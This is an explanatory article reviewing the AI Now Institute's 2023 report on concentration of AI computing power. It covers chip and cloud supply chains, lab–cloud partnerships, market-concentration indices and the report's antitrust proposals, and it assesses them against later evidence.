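# "Computational Power and AI": the AI Now Institute's 2023 report on who controls AI computing power

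## What is the report, and what does it argue?

*Computational Power and AI*, by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West, is a report on the computing power behind large AI models and the companies that control it. The AI Now Institute, a New York think tank that studies the social implications of technology, published it in September 2023. Vipra was then a research fellow there, and Myers West was the managing director. Most of its nearly fifty pages are a primer on chips, data centres and what they cost. The rest is an argument about market power, with proposals for what governments should do about it.

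In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, asked the public about business practices in cloud computing. The report's argument first appeared in a response that Vipra and Myers West filed on 21 June. *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* (2023) argued that concentration in the cloud market and the development of AI reinforce each other. According to the AI Now Institute, the comment drew on forthcoming research that Vipra led. The report followed three months later and kept the comment's main reasoning and some of its wording. The institute's annual report in April had already focused on concentrated power in the tech industry. One reason for singling out computing power, according to Vipra, was that regulators can grasp it more easily than data, which is abstract and which companies keep hidden.

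### What "compute" means

People in the field shorten "computing power" to "compute", and they use the word loosely. It can mean the number of calculations a task needs, or the hardware alone. Vipra and Myers West mostly mean a whole stack of equipment and software, with five layers:

1. chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many small calculations at the same time;
2. software that lets programmers use these specialised chips;
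3. programming languages for particular kinds of task, which developers can tune for machine learning;
4. software for managing data;
5. the cabling, servers and cooling that let thousands of chips in a data centre work together.

Computing work is measured in floating point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that can represent both very large and very small values. FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That would take more than 600 years at a quadrillion operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one top chip in 2023. Developers therefore run thousands of chips side by side, but the chips never sustain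 their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Training builds a model, and inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests. A single answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than training. One large cloud provider estimated that its business customers spent 3 to 4.5% of their compute infrastructure budgets on training and 4 to 4.5% on inference.

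### Four premises

Vipra and Myers West's argument depends on four premises, though they do not number them. First, AI models become more capable as developers put more compute into them. Second, demand for compute has outrun supply. Third, a few firms control the supply, chiefly the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Fourth, those firms use their position to entrench themselves. If all four are true, whoever controls compute has a large say in who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits from it.

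*Computational Power and AI* supports the link between capability and scale with what AI researchers had largely concluded by 2023, and with how fast developers were increasing compute. Until about 2010, the compute used in AI models doubled every 21.3 months. Then deep learning, a technique that trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, took hold, and the doubling time fell to 5.7 months. From 2015, a separate class of very large models appeared. They used about a hundred times as much compute as their contemporaries, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months. Growth among the largest models has since sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

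Training costs rose too, though the figures for any one model are uncertain. Vipra and Myers West put the final training run of GPT-3, from 2020, at between $500,000 and $4.6 million. They put GPT-4's final run at about $50 million and its overall cost at probably more than $100 million, since developers also use compute on trial and error before the final run. In their FTC comment, they had put the final run at $40 million, citing *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), in which Epoch AI warns that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates. OpenAI has not published a precise figure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that the cost was "more than" $100 million, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*.

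A shortage of GPUs was evident in 2023. Nvidia's H100 was in high demand. Nvidia advertised it as nine times faster at training than its predecessor, though the AI company MosaicML reported a speedup of about 2.3 times. A server with eight H100s cost $300,000 to $400,000, only TSMC could make the chip, and the waiting list was long. Microsoft listed the availability of GPUs as a risk factor in its annual report and reportedly rationed them among its teams. Sam Altman told Congress that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that it would rather have fewer people using its product.

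That wait for chips was specific to 2023. Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s that year and 2 million in 2024, according to public estimates collected in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, three times Nvidia's entire 2023 shipment. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate at which frontier training runs have been growing. If both rates persist, the biggest runs will use a rising share of the world's chips, and the cost of computing power will be a bigger problem for newcomers than the wait for it.

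### Why large models won, and why firms hurry

To help explain why the field settled on scale despite its expense, "Computational Power and AI" cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery". Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is the best idea. Neural networks were an old idea that researchers neglected for decades, until suitable chips came along. Hooker expects the cost of straying from the mainstream to rise as chips become more specialised.

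A technical detail elsewhere in the report shows how this can work. Nvidia's H100 chip calculates more than six times as fast as its A100, but moves data to and from memory only 1.65 times as fast. Such hardware is best suited to designs that do a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data they fetch, and larger models tend to do this. "Computational Power and AI" also describes an economic motive. Cloud companies have already spent enormous sums on this equipment, so they benefit when AI stays large-scale.

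This is in slight tension with the premise that capability follows scale. If the preference for large models is partly an accident of hardware and partly a product of commercial interest, scale may be only the best of the methods that have been properly funded. Both claims can be true, but the hardware lottery is very hard to test because the ideas that lost it never got the billions of dollars needed to show how good they were.

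Vipra and Myers West call another effect of the same market "toxic competition." In the FTC comment, they describe firms rushing to deploy AI systems without adequate infrastructure, guardrails or testing, because each wants the advantage of being first. Their main evidence is a newspaper report that ChatGPT's launch had set off a "code red" at Google. Their concern is that a few giants compete hard for speed and neglect safety, whereas the usual complaint about concentrated markets is that firms compete too little.

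The haste was real, but the evidence that concentration caused it is thin. "Computational Power and AI" offers a plausible mechanism: a cloud company that releases a popular model first can also tie customers to its cloud, so it stands to gain more than the model's own revenue. The report doesn't compare this market with a less concentrated one, which would help separate this effect from ordinary rivalry. A market with twenty strong AI developers might race harder than one with three, since each would have more rivals to fear.

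### Does capability still follow scale?

Small models are the obvious challenge to the report's argument, because control of compute would matter much less if a cheap model could learn to do what an expensive one does. This looked possible in early 2023, when Stanford researchers further trained Meta's LLaMA model on answers from ChatGPT. The resulting model, Alpaca, seemed to come close to ChatGPT's performance.

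Vipra and Myers West concluded that this was mostly an illusion. They relied on a May 2023 paper by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, who found that such imitation models pick up a larger model's style but not its substance. More imitation data did not close the gap in capability, but starting from a bigger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a specific skill is easier to copy than general ability, and this exception has turned out to matter a lot. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained small, downloadable models on reasoning that its much larger R1 model had written out step by step. One with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did far better at competition mathematics than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning instead, a gain in ability and not just style.

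So the report's conclusion about small models was too sweeping. Training a small model on a large one's output, known as distillation, makes it cheaper to follow the leading developers, but someone has to build the large model first, in this case R1.

Efficiency gains also make a fixed level of AI capability cheaper to reach. The report itself cites an OpenAI estimate that, through better algorithms alone, matching a 2012 model took 44 times less compute in 2020. For frontier models, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) put the growth of raw training compute at fourfold a year and of "effective" compute, which also counts efficiency gains, at tenfold, implying that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these two gains imply that the price of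 reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of about 3.7 each year.

If a model cost roughly $100 million to train in 2023, an equally good one would cost about $2 million three years later. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, which would take it from $100 million to more than $4 billion over the same period. The rates come from different periods, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the two costs are clearly diverging. The 2023 claim that a serious competitor must build ever larger models holds for firms that want to lead, but not for the many uses where last year's capability is good enough. Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Meyer in 2024 that small models fine-tuned for one job, such as turning plain-language requests into database queries, could already beat GPT-4 at that job.

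Later developments support the report's emphasis on compute more than its emphasis on "larger" models. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Reasoning was an advance in method, but these models also use substantial compute when they answer. Epoch AI concludes that scale dominates the story of AI progress, which is a fair reading of the evidence since 2023 if scale includes the compute used for answering as well as for training.

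### A bottle of water and the whole of GDP

Two of the report's most quotable claims do not survive a look at their sources in quite the form the authors gave them.

The first is that every ChatGPT prompt is equivalent to pouring out an entire bottle of water. The report cites *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), but the current text of that paper gives a much lower figure of one 500 ml bottle for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length GPT-3 responses. A later revision does not explain the error, because co-author Shaolei Ren had told Syed in April 2023 that a bottle covered 20 to 50 questions and answers (*The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, 2023).

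Li and colleagues assume that each request uses 0.004 kWh of server energy. At Microsoft's average US data centre, cooling evaporates 0.55 litres of water per kWh. Power stations consume another 3.14 litres per kWh generated, which is multiplied by 1.17 because the building draws more electricity than its servers do. The total is 0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14), or about 17 ml per request. The report's claim is therefore too high by a factor of about 30, although Li and colleagues consider their estimate conservative and think the real figure could be several times higher.

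Newer figures are even lower. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.26 ml for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that this excludes the water used to generate electricity, so the fair comparison is with the 2.2 ml of on-site water in the GPT-3 estimate rather than the full 17 ml. Even with low figures per prompt, the total is not small. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) projected that OpenAI's GPT-4o alone would evaporate between 1.3 and 1.6 billion litres in a year.

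The other claim is that compute costs could exceed the entire US GDP by 2037 if models keep growing at the current pace. It comes from "This Can't Go On(?)", a June 2023 blog post by Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute. The projection depends entirely on that growth continuing, and its result is a reason to expect that it won't. When Meyer asked about the projection the following year, Heim said that "at some point you will hit the limits", and that even spending 1% of GDP on a single training run would require very good capabilities in return.

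The projected date also depends heavily on the growth rate. A training bill of $100 million in 2023, growing 3.5-fold a year, would pass US GDP, taken as about $30 trillion, in 2033. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* instead tracks the hardware cost of the leading system, which grows 1.9-fold a year and would reach about $200 billion in 2030. At that rate, it would pass $30 trillion around 2038. Money will probably run short well before either date. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Such a slowdown would weaken the report's argument, because the frontier would no longer be pulling away from rivals and efficiency gains would bring them closer to it.

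## Who controls compute, and how do AI labs depend on them?

The report's third premise, that a few firms control the supply of compute, is much more accurate for chips than for cloud services. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies lead the cloud market, but it also has many smaller sellers, and the three companies' influence over AI labs comes more from contracts and shareholdings than from market share.

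### From design to data centre

In 2023 only Nvidia, AMD and Intel designed state-of-the-art GPUs, and Vipra and Myers West put Nvidia at least a year ahead of the other two. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, also design AI chips. Google has tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon has Trainium and Inferentia, and Microsoft has Maia. Customers can use these chips only by renting time on the designer's cloud, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

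Nvidia and AMD send their designs to TSMC, which turns them into circuits on silicon wafers. Samsung and Intel could also make leading-edge chips in 2023, but they were about a year behind, and TSMC took 70 to 80% of the revenue. The main barrier is cost. A fabrication plant cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. Vipra and Myers West cite a 2020 analysis in which fabrication costs were growing 11% a year and design costs 24%, while the semiconductor market grew only 7%. Over ten years at those rates, fabrication costs nearly triple and design costs rise more than eightfold, but the market only doubles, so it can support fewer and fewer firms. The AI boom has probably offset some of this by enlarging the market, but a new firm still has to pay for a plant before it can sell any chips.

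TSMC depends in turn on ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment needed for the most advanced chips. This equipment uses very short wavelengths of light to print very small features. ASML is therefore a chokepoint, a supplier that buyers further along the chain can't avoid.

The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to stacks of fast memory so that data moves quickly between them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of this work at about 90%. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of the memory. Packaging can undo the benefit of building factories outside Taiwan. In 2023, for example, TSMC was building a plant in Arizona, but chips made there would still have had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

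The finished chips go into data centres, where the barrier to entry is again the size of the investment. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13 billion in one quarter that year, mostly on servers and data centres.

### Nvidia's hardware, software and waiting list

Nvidia's H100 was the leading chip for training large models in 2023, though hardware alone does not explain the company's lead. AMD's MI200 reportedly beat Nvidia's older A100 on many measures, but Vipra and Myers West say AMD lacked a comparable set of software.

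CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, works only with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers used it. Programmers have built a large collection of libraries around it, for example to manage memory efficiently. A team that switches to another company's chips has to replace those libraries, rewrite and retune its code, and find people who know the new hardware. A rival chip therefore has to be good enough to justify the cost of switching as well as its price.

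The largest buyers can more easily do without CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. OpenAI wrote Triton, an open-source alternative, although in 2023 it still ran only on Nvidia's GPUs. Google trained its PaLM and PaLM 2 models on its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic used TPUs too, so it was already possible to build a large model without CUDA. But a lab that leaves Nvidia for TPUs becomes more dependent on Google, which sells competing models. Vipra and Myers West report that some AI companies hesitated to use cloud companies' chips because they feared being locked in.

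Scarcity also gave Nvidia the power to decide who got H100s first, because it had a long waiting list instead of raising its price until some buyers dropped out. According to press reports that Vipra and Myers West cite, it favoured small cloud companies over Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all working on their own chips.

CoreWeave shows how much a company could gain from Nvidia's favour. Nvidia gave the former cryptocurrency-mining business early access to H100 chips in November 2022 and later invested $100 million in it. In August 2023, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from Magnetar and Blackstone. "Computational Power and AI" gives two accounts of what secured the loan: the H100s in one passage and Nvidia's investment in another. It cites the same Reuters story for both, and the story's headline says the collateral was Nvidia chips. The chips are also more plausible as collateral,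 because lenders can seize and resell scarce chips, while $100 million would cover less than a twentieth of the debt.

Even Microsoft rented Nvidia's chips from CoreWeave, a company in which Nvidia held a stake, in a deal potentially worth billions of dollars. Nvidia also entered the cloud business directly. It used the promise of H100s to persuade Microsoft, Google and Oracle to lease it servers in their own data centres, which it then rented to AI developers at a premium. Amazon was not part of the arrangement.

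Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud market, reported in *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* that CoreWeave's cloud revenue had passed $1.5 billion a quarter at the end of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about 2% of a $168 billion market, or roughly $3 billion. Nvidia's choices thus made the cloud market somewhat more competitive, though CoreWeave owed its start to Nvidia.

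### How cloud companies tie in the labs

Labs need more compute than they can pay for out of revenue, and cloud companies have it. According to Vipra and Myers West, the cloud company usually offers a lab a deep discount early on, sometimes before the lab has launched a product, and takes a shareholding as part of the deal. They say the cost of compute was the main reason that OpenAI accepted Microsoft's investment and DeepMind sold itself to Google.

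Microsoft and OpenAI had the closest arrangement between a cloud provider and an AI lab in 2023. Microsoft was investing $10 billion in OpenAI, and its Azure cloud was OpenAI's exclusive provider for training and inference. Microsoft also had the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models to cloud customers. Anthropic had a looser arrangement with Google, which had paid $300 million for a 10% stake and was the lab's "preferred" cloud provider until Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

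In their report, FTC staff examined these three partnerships using internal documents that Vipra and Myers West could not have obtained. The agency used its legal power to demand the documents from all five companies, which supplied them until September 2024. The published version omits many details and often leaves unclear which partnership a clause belongs to, but it confirms much of the 2023 account.

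In return for investment, the labs promised to buy cloud services from their investors, which the staff call "circular spending". By January 2025, public reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested, and at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment that came with Amazon's second $4 billion. In effect, a lab pays for much of its compute with shares. The cloud company's risk is also limited. One noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the equipment's capacity or use it itself.

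Some labs received discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones, such as Google's offer of around 56% off some GPU rentals for customers who committed for three years. The FTC staff did not study what other large customers negotiated privately, so it is unclear how far the partners' prices put rival labs at a disadvantage.

Other clauses restricted what a lab could do with its own models. At least one lab could not release a new model on its own service earlier than on its partner's cloud, or in a substantially better version. That removed a reason for customers to deal with the lab directly.

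The partnerships also gave cloud companies knowledge they could use to compete with the labs. At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that Microsoft had the people, compute and data to continue the work by itself if OpenAI disappeared.

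The FTC staff did not conclude that the deals harmed competition or broke the law. They said a full analysis would need evidence from companies outside the partnerships. Their findings show that the labs had accepted the kinds of ties the 2023 report described, but not that rivals lost access to compute as a result.

### Are labs freer with several suppliers?

Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, it can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, and new products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

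Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that by then OpenAI already had deals with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract. The deal has the structure the FTC staff described, on a much larger scale, with OpenAI's total spending commitment nearly three times Amazon's maximum investment. It also adds new exclusivity, since Amazon's cloud is the only outside one that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

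Anthropic has had two large cloud investors since 2023 but has deepened its ties with one of them, Amazon. In November 2024 it named Amazon its primary training partner and said it would train and run future models on Amazon's chips. Engineers from the two companies were also working together to design later versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. This gives Anthropic an alternative to Nvidia and some influence over the hardware, but leaving Amazon would become harder as Anthropic's models and Amazon's chips are more closely fitted to each other.

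A lab with several suppliers can use competing offers to negotiate and is less exposed if one supplier raises prices or runs short, so it is better placed than OpenAI was in 2023. But its new suppliers are mostly the same few hyperscalers, and long spending commitments limit how quickly it can switch. Changing chip designer does even less to reduce dependence on TSMC for manufacturing, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft, like Nvidia, have few alternatives to it.

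Cloud companies now also depend on large AI labs. A company that builds data centres for a $100 billion contract depends on that customer staying in business, and it would find that much capacity harder to resell than the equipment behind a $4 billion deal. This gives OpenAI leverage that a small lab with a few million dollars of cloud credits doesn't have.

### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

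The 2023 report gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,653. Other firms held the remaining 35%, so the index was higher than that, but probably not by much. Seven firms the size of Oracle, which had about 5%, would have added only 175 points, for a total of 1,828. Most of the other firms were much smaller than Oracle, so the cloud market was almost certainly below the threshold.

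Akimitsu, using data from Synergy, gives a lower figure of 1,410 for 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three leaders' shares at 29%, 20% and 13% in the third quarter of that year. The squares of those shares add up to 1,410, so Akimitsu's figure evidently counts the same three firms and is comparable with the 1,653.

The fall may be partly an artefact of the data. Synergy's 2025 release puts the three firms' combined share at 61% in late 2023, while the report's figures for early 2023 add up to 65%, which suggests that the series has changed. In the newer data, the combined share rose to 63% by 2025, although Amazon's share fell. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the latest shares as 26%, 19% and 16%, whose squares sum to 1,293. Including the six other firms with at least 2% adds 53 points.

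The table shows these results alongside the steps further up the supply chain. The cloud figures for 2023 and 2026 and the accelerator figure are derived from published market shares, and the others are Akimitsu's.

| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, early 2023 | 65% (three firms) | at least 1,653 |
| Cloud, third quarter of 2025 | 63% (three firms) | at least 1,410 |
| Cloud, third quarter of 2026 | 61% (three firms) | at least 1,293 |
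| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | at least 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Accelerators are the chips that do AI calculations. The 86% is an analyst estimate, so the index based on it is less certain than it looks in the table, but the difference between cloud and chips is far too large to be a measurement error. Vipra and Myers West called compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain", which is accurate for the steps that produce the chips.

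The market for AI models is even less concentrated. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 from usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A dozen suppliers compete there despite the monopolies upstream, which counts against the argument that whoever controls compute decides who can build AI. However, OpenRouter is a single platform that suits developers who want to switch between models, and its data don't include people who use ChatGPT directly.

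A high index also doesn't show how a supplier could use its position. Akimitsu explains this with cost shares: if an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. China produces 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, but gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that the danger is losing the supply, not paying more for it. Servers, by contrast, make up 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI, so a 10% rise in server prices would add about 6% to that total. A dominant chip designer can therefore hurt its customers by raising prices as well as by refusing to supply them.

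The low cloud index understates the hyperscalers' hold on labs. It would be the same whether customers could switch providers in a day or had to rewrite their software and break an eight-year contract. It treats each market separately, so it doesn't reflect that Google designs chips, rents them out, builds models and owns part of Anthropic. A stake in a lab doesn't change a cloud company's market share, and so doesn't change the index, even if it affects which labs the company wants to supply.

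The cloud figures also cover a much broader market than the one that matters most to a leading lab. They include servers and storage rented for purposes other than AI, and they leave out the compute that Google and Amazon use for their own models. Vipra and Myers West cite an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could host an AI supercomputer in 2023, and few of those would have been big enough for the largest training runs. An index of the companies able to host such a run would probably be well above 1,293, but how much higher depends on whether newer sellers such as Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX can offer enough chips in one place.

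## What antitrust measures does the report propose, and would they work?

Vipra and Myers West propose seven antitrust measures, three of which would split companies along the layers of the compute stack. Of these three, the best supported is separating AI models from cloud services. Stopping cloud companies from designing chips is the weakest, because their chips are among the main rivals to Nvidia's. Competition authorities have imposed neither measure, and have mostly relied on merger control and on making it easier to switch clouds.

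### The seven proposals

Vipra and Myers West present the measures as "potential regulatory approaches", without size thresholds or draft legislation.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Separate cloud services from chip design | Customers who build on a cloud company's own chips find it hard to leave |
| Separate compute hardware from software, or make them interoperable | Reliance on CUDA keeps developers on Nvidia's chips |
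| Separate AI model development from cloud infrastructure | Cloud companies have reason to favour their own models and to rush them out |
| Make key compute providers serve all customers on equal terms | A provider can disadvantage customers that compete with it |
| Enforce merger law early | Takeovers can entrench a firm before anyone proves harm |
| Pursue anticompetitive conduct | Firms bundle hardware with software and use restrictive licences |
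| Apply platform rules to AI marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock | A cloud company can use its marketplace to gain ground in AI models |

A structural separation bars a firm in one layer of a supply chain from operating in another. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman, gives the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railroads from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake. Without this rule, a railroad that owned a coal mine could give its own coal better service than a competitor's.

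In their FTC comment, Vipra and Myers West expected separation to stop cloud companies from favouring their own AI products and chip designers from favouring their own software. They also expected it to remove firms' incentive to bundle products from different layers, ease the toxic competition to release AI products first, and make it clearer which company was responsible for what in an AI system.

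The first two effects follow almost directly from the rule, since a company with no AI model has none to favour. The third is doubtful, because independent labs also want to be first. OpenAI did not own a cloud business when its ChatGPT alarmed Google.

### Should cloud companies stop designing chips?

Cloud companies' own chips create lock-in because only the designer's cloud offers them. But Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and the hyperscalers have the money and the motive to develop alternatives. Vipra and Myers West themselves observe in their comment that cloud providers design chips partly to depend less on Nvidia. *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Albrecht and Manne, 2023), a submission to the same FTC inquiry, describes Trainium as a competitor to Nvidia's products.

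The effect of a ban would depend on what happened to the chip businesses. If Google closed its TPU programme, Nvidia would lose a major rival. If Google sold the programme to an independent company, that company could supply every cloud provider, and customers would have more choice. But the programme would lose the guaranteed buyer that makes it safer to spend heavily on a design years before the chips are ready.

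Later proposals from people sympathetic to AI Now's aims do not include this separation of chips from cloud services. Narechania and Sitaraman consider it an open question whether integrating the two is beneficial, and suggest that regulators hold off on separating them and use other tools, such as interoperability rules. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a blueprint for federal legislation, would separate cloud services from AI models and applications, but not from chips. All three thank Myers West for her comments. Requiring cloud companies to sell their chips to other data centres would be a narrower way to reduce lock-in, and would leave Nvidia's rivals in place.

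### Could Nvidia's software work on other chips?

Taken literally, separating Nvidia's hardware from its software would mean handing CUDA to another company. The new owner would have good reason to support chips from AMD and Intel. But CUDA has to match the chip's design closely, so Nvidia and the new owner would still need to work together on each new generation of chips.

Interoperability looks more practical. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how American regulators made telephone companies connect to each other's networks and let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider. These rules made switching easier without breaking up any company. An equivalent rule for CUDA would let programs written for Nvidia's chips run on other chips.

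Unlike a phone number moved to a new carrier, a program moved to another chip can work and still be too slow to use. Vipra and Myers West similarly write that open-source frameworks could technically replace some proprietary software but would be "impractically slow". A regulator would therefore have to decide how much speed customers should be able to keep when they switch, and revisit the question with each new generation of chips. It would also have to consider Nvidia's incentives. In a 2004 telecommunications case, the US Supreme Court warned that forcing a firm to share the source of its advantage may discourage investment, and Nvidia would have less reason to improve CUDA if every improvement also helped AMD.

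### Should cloud companies stop developing AI models?

A company that both rents compute to AI labs and competes with them has a reason to charge them more or serve them last. Separating the two businesses removes that reason, and it is simple to enforce because regulators only have to check whether a company runs the prohibited business. Under a nondiscrimination rule, they have to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to accuse a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider nondiscrimination second best on its own, but they would combine it with separation because an independent cloud company could still favour one customer over another. Amazon, for example, would have reason to favour OpenAI because of their $100 billion contract, even if Amazon had no models of its own or shares in labs.

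The standard economic objection is the double markup, which the economist Joseph Spengler analysed in 1950. Akimitsu explains that a chain of monopolies selling to one another charges more and produces less than a single integrated firm.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of an AI service at price P, and supplying each unit costs nothing. A monopolist that owns both the cloud company and the AI lab earns the most by charging 50 and selling 50 units. If the two are separate monopolists, the cloud company charges the lab w for the compute needed to supply each unit. The lab's best price is then (100 + w)/2, at which it sells (100 − w)/2 units. The cloud company earns the most by setting w at 50, so the lab charges 75 and sells 25 units. The price to customers is 50% higher than under the single owner, and the two firms' combined profit falls from 2,500 to 1,875.

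The double markup arises only if both firms have market power and trade at a simple price per unit. In practice, labs negotiate discounts and long-term commitments, which can reduce or remove the extra markup. Market power also strengthens the case for separation, because a cloud company that can impose a large markup can probably also deny a rival lab the compute it needs. The double markup is therefore a drawback to weigh against the benefits of separation, but it is not enough to rule separation out.

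Economies of scale are a weaker objection, because separating the layers would leave each one as large as before. Amazon's cloud business would still buy chips and electricity in bulk if it had no AI models. But it might lose some coordination, such as designing models and data centres together or using idle servers for its own training runs.

### Where would the labs get their money?

Vipra and Myers West do not say whether a cloud company could keep a minority stake in an AI lab. But *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), published the same month, suggests that regulators could bar cloud providers from investing in model developers. Such a rule would require Microsoft to sell its shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to sell theirs in Anthropic.

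In 2023, cutting off cloud companies' investment could have severely damaged the AI labs the measure was meant to free, because they had few other ways to pay for compute. The largest labs now have more options. In 2025, SoftBank, which is not a major cloud company, led a funding round of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. A lab that lost a cloud company's investment might also escape some of the spending commitments attached to it. Cloud companies could still offer compute on credit without taking shares.

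Smaller labs would find the change harder, especially if separation came with strict equal pricing. Narechania and Sitaraman want cloud companies to charge transparent, uniform and public prices. Unless the rules made an exception for new firms, uniform pricing would end the credits and early discounts that many start-ups rely on.

Separation may cost the cloud companies' owners less than it seems. Ramzanali points out that a parent company that divests its cloud business gets something of value in return, and that investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. An independent cloud company might also win customers who don't want to buy from a competitor.

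Ramzanali's version has a large gap because it exempts private clouds, the data centres that a company runs for its own use. Meta could keep training models in its own data centres, and Google could presumably do the same after selling its public cloud business, so the richest developers would keep the advantage of owning their compute. Smaller labs would gain a neutral supplier but would still have to pay for all the compute they used.

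### The case for leaving the market alone

Albrecht and Manne urged the FTC to be cautious because they saw falling prices and plenty of rivalry in the cloud market. The price of Amazon's basic storage service fell from 14 cents per gigabyte per month in November 2010 to 2.3 cents in May 2023. A study they cite found that Amazon's quality-adjusted prices for computing fell about 7% a year from 2009 to 2016, and faster after Microsoft began posting its own prices in 2014. In one survey, 70% of companies that used the cloud had more than one provider. Dropbox left Amazon to build its own infrastructure, and Netflix rents from Amazon even though it competes with Amazon's video service.

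This is good evidence about ordinary cloud services but weaker evidence about AI. Albrecht and Manne themselves cite a 2022 report that the price of renting GPUs had been flat at Amazon since at least 2017 and at Google since at least 2019. They plausibly attribute this to demand for chips and supply shortages, but an AI lab needs GPUs much more than cheap storage. Customers who use several clouds also can't necessarily move a given job between them easily. Amazon charged nothing to bring data in but 9 cents per gigabyte to take it out after a small free allowance, or roughly $900 for 10 terabytes.

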